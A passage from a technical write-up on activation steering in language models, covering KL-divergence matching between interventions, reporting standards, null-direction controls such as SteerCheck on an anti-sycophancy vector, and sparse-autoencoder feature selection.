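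The number of tokens is therefore part of the measure. A KL divergence on the first token is exact and takes little compute, but it doesn't measure what happens later. Cai and colleagues, for example, found that a steering method did slightly better than prompting on the first decision but much worse on follow-up.

### What an average can hide

Suppose one intervention produces a KL divergence of 0.1 nats on each of 30 prompts, and another produces 3 nats on one prompt and none on the other 29. Averaged over the prompts, both have a KL strength of 0.1 nats. If the clean model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each on every prompt, the first intervention shifts them to about 71% and 29% on every prompt. The second shifts them to 99.94% and 0.06% on one prompt, which nearly guarantees the output there, and leaves the other prompts unchanged.

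The two interventions would not match under Jensen–Shannon divergence, which would average 0.024 nats for the first and 0.007 for the second. Neither measure on its own shows that the second intervention has one extreme case. A percentile can also fail to show it, since the median and the 95th percentile of the intervention's thirty values are both zero. The maximum does show it, but it should be reported with the number of prompts because it tends to grow with that number.

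Real steering is uneven across positions as well. In one analysis, Cheng and colleagues kept only the positions where steering changed the output by more than a threshold, measured in intervened-first KL. Of the 153,896 positions for Gemma 2 2B, 31,100 (20%) shifted by at least 1 nat and 2,423 (1.6%) by at least 5 nats. An average over all positions would be a poor measure of the effect where refusal is decided.

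When answers differ in length, the result also depends on how we average. Suppose one answer has 10 tokens with 1 nat each and another has 90 tokens with no change. The average is 0.1 nats per token if we pool the tokens, and 0.5 if we average within each answer first. If we add up the nats in each answer and then average, it is 5 nats per answer. All three are legitimate, but they give different weight to short answers, and a method can change its score by making answers shorter or longer. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* notes that a token average is a fixed fraction of the whole-answer KL only when all answers have the same length.

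### What a report has to state

Changing only the temperature, the number by which the program divides the logits before applying the softmax, can change the KL. At temperature 0.5, the intervention that raised the last token to 0.97 has a clean-first KL of 8.3 nats instead of 3.2. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token, the KL is zero if both models pick the same one and infinite if they don't.

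The other setting is how much of the vocabulary the calculation covers. *When Top-K Misses the Decision* (2026) computes Jensen–Shannon divergence at temperature 0.9 over only the 32 tokens most probable under a teacher model, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one. This cutoff can exclude the token that an intervention forces. If we keep only the clean model's top three tokens in the four-token example, the clean-first KL is 0.105 nats whether the last token has probability 0.97 or 0.997.

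*SAF-OPD* (2026) avoids the full vocabulary differently, by using only the token that the model wrote at each position. It takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities for that token, capped at 20 in either direction. Apart from the cap, this gives the right KL on average if the tokens come from the first distribution, but single values are noisy. When the last token has probability 0.97, a sampled token gives 2.97 nats 97% of the time and between −2.7 and −3.9 otherwise, for an average of 2.78.

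Anyone who wants to repeat a matched comparison therefore needs to know:

- **Divergence and order:** which distribution comes first, and whether the unit is nats or bits (the limit of Jensen–Shannon is 0.69 in nats and 1 in bits).
- **Prompts:** how many there are, where they come from, and whether the wanted behaviour should appear on them.
- **Positions:** where the intervention acts, and at which tokens the researcher reads the output.
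- **Horizon:** how many tokens the measure covers, which model or person wrote them, and whether the value is a sum or an average.
- **Temperature and vocabulary:** including any cut to the most probable tokens or any estimate from samples.
- **Mean and maximum:** over prompts and over positions, for every method in the comparison.

A paper can report this in a sentence or two, for example, "The mean clean-first KL is 0.10 nats per token, and the largest value on any prompt is 0.4, over the first 16 tokens of the clean model's answers to 200 recipe requests. We steered at every position and computed the KL over the full vocabulary at temperature 1."

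## What a fixed strength can and cannot rule out

Paulo and colleagues proposed KL strength so that a method can't look good merely by forcing the model's output, but two interventions matched at 5 nats can both force the output. Researchers also hope that matching will keep them from mistaking general disruption for a meaningful effect, because a model that malfunctions slightly may change its answers too. Whether matching prevents either problem depends on how high the shared KL is and on the text used to measure it.

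### How much forcing a KL limit allows

Suppose a token has probability $q$ in the clean distribution and $r$ in the intervened one. To find the least KL that this change requires, we can merge all other tokens into a single outcome with probabilities $1-q$ and $1-r$. The clean-first KL then splits exactly into three terms:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = q\ln\frac{q}{r} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-r} + (1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{rest}}\,\|\,p'_{\text{rest}})$$

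Here $p_{\text{rest}}$ and $p'_{\text{rest}}$ are the two distributions over the other tokens, rescaled to sum to one. The last term is never negative, so the KL is at least the sum of the first two. That sum grows as $r$ rises above $q$, so limiting the KL also limits $r$. For example, raising a token's probability from 0.05 to 0.71 requires a KL of at least $0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.71} + 0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.29}$, which is about 1 nat. The KL equals this minimum when the probabilities of all other tokens shrink by the same factor.

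The table gives the highest probability a token can reach on one prompt under different limits:

| Clean probability | 0.1 nats | 0.5 nats | 1 nat | 3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.999 |

A limit of 0.1 nats prevents an intervention from forcing a token that had a clean probability of 5%, but a limit of 3 nats doesn't. The same calculation works for a set of tokens, such as all cheerful words, if we treat all the tokens outside the set as a single outcome.

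The first row is a little disappointing, because a clean-first limit of $\kappa$ nats lets a token reach a probability of almost $1-e^{-\kappa}$ no matter how rare it was. At 1 nat, that is 63%. An intervened-first limit of 1 nat would keep a token with a clean probability of 0.1% from rising above about 22%, which is another reason to report the KL in that order as well.

KL strength is an average over prompts. The bound also holds for averages, because the sum of the first two terms is a convex function of $q$ and $r$. If a token's probability averages 5% without the intervention and the KL averages 0.1 nats, the token's probability with the intervention averages at most 21%. An intervention with low KL strength therefore can't force such a token on most prompts, but it could still do so on a few.

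### Where the bound gives little protection

A small KL can make an already likely token nearly certain. If the clean model begins its answer with "I" 90% of the time, 0.1 nats is enough to raise this to 98%. The prompts in Paulo and colleagues' experiment come from passages where the feature was active, so the tokens a feature promotes may already be fairly likely there. Their intervention score subtracts the score on clean text, which removes part of this advantage.

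A limit per token is also much looser than it looks when answers are long. At 0.1 nats per token, a 16-token answer can have a total KL of 1.6 nats. If we measure the KL on the clean model's own answers, this total is the KL between the two models' distributions over whole answers. If 5% of the clean model's answers mention the Eiffel Tower, a KL of 1.6 nats allows the intervention to raise that share to 85%.

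An off-target budget limits forcing only on the neutral text, and LLaMA's abstentions rose sharply even under Sadeghi and Becker's very small budget. *SteerCheck* reports a more extreme case from an exploratory sweep, where the neutral KL was only 0.00000008 nats but the effect on what the study calls the fit head was about 70.7. When KL on neutral text is that small, staying within the budget is practically no evidence about the behaviour.

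Measuring KL on the steered prompt itself controls the effect better, but the reason it does so also makes the comparison less informative. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (*Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, 2026) pushed a model's activations on one sentence toward those on a partner sentence, for example to make the model prefer "are" to "is". They computed the push from the same SAE features in two ways, then scaled one version to match the other in either length or clean-first KL on the steered prompt.

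On 304 new inputs to Llama 3.1 8B, the two versions' effects on the gap between the answer logits differed by an average of 0.181 when matched for length and 0.021 when matched for KL. The reference version made the model prefer the partner sentence's answer in 175 cases. When matched for length, the other version failed to do this in 11 of those cases and did it in one case where the reference version had not. When matched for KL, both versions led the model to prefer the same answer on every input.

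The KL includes the probabilities of the two answers, so matching it partly determines the effect that researchers want to compare. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried removing the two answers from the KL calculation. Compared with no rescaling, this brought the effects closer together for "is" and "are" but moved them further apart for "himself" and "herself". On 24 of the gender inputs, matching the length separately at each token position gave a smaller average difference than matching the full KL (0.012 compared with 0.047).

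### Random directions at the same KL

Even if equal KL doesn't guarantee equal effects, a researcher can test whether other directions would have produced the same effect at the same KL. Luo, Liang and Xuan designed *SteerCheck* to do this for activation steering.

Their main experiment used a CAA vector against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They added it at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B, at every position after the prompt, and tested it on 128 items with two possible answers each. On average, the vector changed the difference between the answers' logits by 4.23 in the intended direction.

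They compared the vector with three kinds of null direction:

- **Random directions** are equally likely to point anywhere in activation space.
- **Principal-component directions** are random mixtures of the eight directions in which activations vary most.
- **Scrambled-label directions** come from the same paired examples as the CAA vector, but a coin flip decides for each pair which example counts as showing the behaviour.

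Luo and colleagues drew 320 directions of each kind and set every coefficient so that the clean-first KL on neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11 nats over 16 tokens. The search for the coefficients used only these neutral prompts and had no access to the behaviour scores, so they could not tune a direction's strength to its effect on sycophancy.

| Null directions | 95th percentile of the effect | Draws that beat CAA | Adjusted p-value | Share with a cosine above 0.5 to CAA |
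|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Principal components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Scrambled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

The p-values include a correction for three comparisons, and the study set the threshold at 0.01 in advance. The mean effect of CAA therefore met this threshold against the first two kinds of null direction but not against scrambled labels. An earlier run with 100 draws of each kind could not have met it, because the smallest possible adjusted p-value was about 0.03.

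Random directions changed the score by 1.12 on average, which is 26.5% of the effect of CAA. This is surprising because, for small pushes, opposite directions have opposite effects, so random directions should average out to about zero. An average well above zero suggests that disturbing the model in almost any direction moves this score the intended way. One possible reason is that disturbance weakens whatever preference the model had for the sycophantic answer.

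We still can't conclude that about a quarter of the CAA effect is general disruption. The CAA vector changed the score by 4.23, and reversing it changed the score by −3.90. The part of the effect that doesn't depend on the sign is half their sum, or only about 0.17. General disruption may differ between directions.

Random controls had an effect in other work too. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the model OLMo toward and away from the event category SOCIAL. A random direction lowered the SOCIAL score by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at twice that strength. Steering toward the category still beat the random direction by 24 and 34 points, but the study used only one random direction, so we don't know how typical it was.

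The result also depends on the model. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared steering vectors with other directions of equal length. Llama responded selectively to the task's own vector, whereas Qwen responded to several structured directions. A null direction can therefore be a more demanding control in one model than in another.

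### Scrambled labels that still carry the concept

Scrambling the labels is meant to keep the examples and the recipe and remove only the meaning, but it can fail as a control. Suppose the two activations differed by the same vector $d$ in every pair. The scrambled average would then be $d$ multiplied by some number between −1 and 1. After the researcher raised the coefficient to reach the target KL, this null direction would be either the CAA vector itself or its opposite.

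Real pairs differ more than that, so the alignment is only partial. Let $d_i$ be the difference for pair $i$ and $u$ the CAA vector scaled to length one. Luo and colleagues derive an approximation for the typical size of the cosine between a scrambled-label direction and the CAA vector:

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i^{\top}u)^2}{\sum_i \|d_i\|^2}}$$

$A$ is close to 1 if the individual differences lie mostly along the CAA vector, and close to 0 if they mostly point elsewhere. In the main experiment it was 0.61, and the measured standard deviation of the cosines was 0.58. Adding more pairs doesn't solve the problem, because it shortens the scrambled average in every direction, and scaling that average up to the target KL cancels this.

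All four scrambled-label directions that beat the CAA vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 with it. Because the scrambled-label directions included near copies of the CAA vector, the control's failure to separate the vector from them is weak evidence that the steering lacked a specific meaning. Luo and colleagues don't think this alignment invalidates the test. The p-value is correct if, without the intended concept, either example in a pair would have been equally likely to come first, but the alignment limits what a researcher can conclude from it.

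A scrambled direction is as likely to point against the original as along it, so large positive and negative effects can cancel in an average. This can explain why swapped labels had almost no effect on average in Raj's study of trade-off curves, so his controls don't necessarily contradict the result above. *SteerCheck* avoids this cancellation by counting how many individual draws beat the original.

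The effect also varied with how closely each of the 960 null directions aligned with the CAA vector. Directions with a cosine near 0.3 produced 73% of the CAA effect, those near 0.5 produced 85%, and those near −0.9 produced −80%. The sign and the direction therefore matter at equal KL, which is good evidence that general disruption isn't the whole explanation. However, a cosine of 0.3 is an angle of about 73 degrees, and vectors that far from the original still produced most of its effect. Beating random directions therefore can't establish that the original is *the* direction for sycophancy.

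Luo and colleagues carried out this alignment analysis after seeing the results, although they had fixed the tests and thresholds beforehand. They did not assign the cosines experimentally, and the pooled groups of null directions differ in ways other than their cosines. The relation between alignment and effect was measured for one behaviour at one layer of one model. The calculation of $A$ covers 21 combinations of dataset and layer, but only from two related series of Qwen models.

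### What else the audit requires

*SteerCheck* requires the CAA vector to have a high average effect and also to do well on the items where it works worst, so that a large gain on some items can't hide harm on others. In the main experiment, the seventh-worst of the 128 effects was −1.50, and the vector failed this part of the test against all three kinds of null direction. Luo and colleagues warn that they don't know how well this part detects a real effect.

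Four positive controls, with 512 items and 999 null directions of each kind, checked whether a vector could pass the complete test at all. Steering from English into French passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Steering toward less toxic text passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. These passes are fragile, because mildly relaxing the assumption behind the scrambled labels undid all three. Still, they show that a vector can pass at a KL of about 0.1 nats.

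Even if a vector against sycophancy passes a test against null directions, it might be making the model contradict its users rather than making it more truthful. To check for this, Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. They scored both models' answers in two ways.

All four combinations of model and score improved when the user was wrong, the result a study of sycophancy would normally report. In three of them, the score fell when the user was right, as we would expect if the model had become more likely to disagree with the user in general. Only one combination, a score in Qwen, met the requirement on both prompts, and even there the share of correct choices when the user was wrong fell slightly, from 79.7% to 78.1%. Matching the KL could not have revealed this problem, because a vector that makes the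 model disagree may hardly affect neutral prompts.

DeepSeek failed on scores but passed on free written answers, and Qwen did the reverse. According to three human raters, steering raised the share of DeepSeek's written answers with the correct fact by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong and by 3 when the user was right. For Qwen, the corresponding changes were 2 points and zero. The answers were limited to 64 tokens and almost all reached that limit, so the test covers only short and usually unfinished answers.

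Luo and colleagues turn these lessons into a protocol with six steps:

1. Choose the neutral prompts, the number of tokens and the target KL before testing the behaviour.
2. Set the coefficients of the real vector and the null directions using only the neutral prompts.
3. Record each direction's cosine with the real vector and plot the effect against it.
4. If null directions come from the same examples, report $A$ and the distribution of their cosines.
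5. Test separately whether the score changes, whether it beats the null directions, whether reversing the vector reverses the effect and whether accuracy improves, for each model and layer.
6. Before reporting a negative result, add artificial directions with known alignment and find out which of them the test can detect.

They require the first three steps and the fifth for a positive claim, and the fourth and sixth for a negative one. The sixth step matters for their own result. The CAA vector they studied had a cosine of 0.154 with the gradient of the behaviour score, and their test was rather insensitive at about that alignment. When they built artificial directions with known cosines to the gradient, those at 0.20 reliably exceeded the 95th percentile of all three kinds of null direction, but those at 0.15 didn't.

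### Easy to describe and useful for steering

Even a meaningful feature may be a poor choice for steering. Arad and colleagues separate output features, which pass their output test, from input features, which respond to particular words in the text. For each feature, they apply the logit lens to its direction and list the 20 highest-scoring tokens.

A feature has a high input score if the tokens that activate it most strongly are on its list. It has a high output score if amplifying it makes a token on that list much more likely. Arad and colleagues tested 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most features that scored high on one measure scored close to zero on the other. Features with high input scores were common in the first half of the layers, and features with high output scores were common in the last third.

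One feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is near zero. Steering with it had no visible effect at low and medium strength. At high strength, the model repeated "school" over and over, as if continuing the phrase "primary school". This text would be as easy to describe and as misleading as the string of E's from the Eiffel Tower feature.

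Features with high output scores can also cause such repetition. A feature for hair with an output score of 0.81 produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair at its best strength and "hair hair hair" at a higher one. Arad and colleagues compute the output score from a single prompt at a large steering factor of 10, so a feature can get a high score by forcing its token. The score is better evidence that a feature can affect the right words than that it does so without forcing them.

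Selecting features by output score helped on AxBench. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the best selection scored 0.546, nearly three times the 0.191 that Wu and colleagues had reported for SAEs. At layer 31, it scored 0.470, compared with their 0.140. But Arad and colleagues scored 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31 without any selection, so selection improved their scores by factors of 1.9 and 1.2. The rest of the gain over the original study probably comes from different instructions or a different judge.

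Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared whole SAEs instead of single features. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and scored each on how well a language model's descriptions of its features predicted which texts activate them, and on how well its features steered on AxBench. Kendall's rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298. If there are no ties, the SAE with better descriptions also steered better in about 65% of pairs.

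Wang and colleagues then kept only features that strongly changed how concentrated the next-token distribution was. This raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma 2 2B. The other models had similar but smaller relative gains. The correlation between interpretability and the gain from this selection was −0.069, and the confidence interval included zero.

They conclude that interpretability and steering diverge even further among the most useful features. The correlation doesn't quite support this, because it uses each SAE's percentage gain over its original score rather than its steering score after selection. An SAE that already steered well had less room for a large percentage gain. The weak positive correlation across all 90 SAEs is more reliable.

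Neither study matched the features by KL. Both selection methods favour features that change the output a lot at a given steering factor, so some of the rejected features may only have needed a larger factor. But a larger factor clearly wouldn't have helped with the feature that responds to "primary".

### Checks that would expose a forced output

The most direct check is whether the intervened text still depends on the prompt. The following measure is a suggestion derived from the definition of a forced output, and none of the studies above reports it. Over $n$ prompts $x_i$, let $\bar p_I$ be the average of the intervened distributions, and compute

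$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_I(\cdot\mid x_i)\,\|\,\bar p_I\big)$$

$V$ is zero if the intervention produces the same distribution on every prompt. Suppose the clean model gives "yes" a probability of 90% on one prompt and 10% on another. Its $V$ is then 0.37 nats. An intervention that moves these probabilities to 98% and 38% reduces $V$ to 0.25 nats, and one that moves both to 97% reduces it to zero. Reporting $V$ for both clean and intervened text would distinguish these interventions, although some loss of variation is natural whenever steering succeeds. For longer text, a judge could try to match each continuation to its prompt.

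Consistency across prompts can't replace this check, because a vector that forces the same output on every prompt is perfectly consistent. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) uses a language model to name the main concept that steering adds to each answer, and treats similar concepts across instructions as a sign that a vector is semantically pure. A vector that made the model write "Yoga" in every answer would probably score very high on this measure.

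Shih and colleagues ran a stricter test of dependence on the prompt. They trained a model to track a hidden state through a series of moves, then edited its internal record of the current state without changing the written text. The model's next state followed from the edited record in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in the other. When they kept the edit and changed the next move, the answer changed with the move, whereas an answer forced by the edit would have stayed the same.

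A simple check for multiple-choice tests is to reassign the answer letters while keeping the steering vector fixed. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, using a dataset in which models judge behaviour as taboo, normal or expected. They built their CAA vectors from prompts where A, B and C stood for these labels in that order. When they reassigned the letters in five different ways, steering still raised the log-likelihood margin of the original target letter by 3.0 to 4.1, while the margin of the intended meaning changed by −1.0 to 2.2.

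Much of the apparent control over moral judgement was therefore a preference for a particular answer letter. But in a broader version of the test, which also varied the answer order and symbols, Qwen followed the answers' meaning more than their letters, and on another dataset the overall result favoured meaning. The original multiple-choice format could not have separated the two explanations at any strength.
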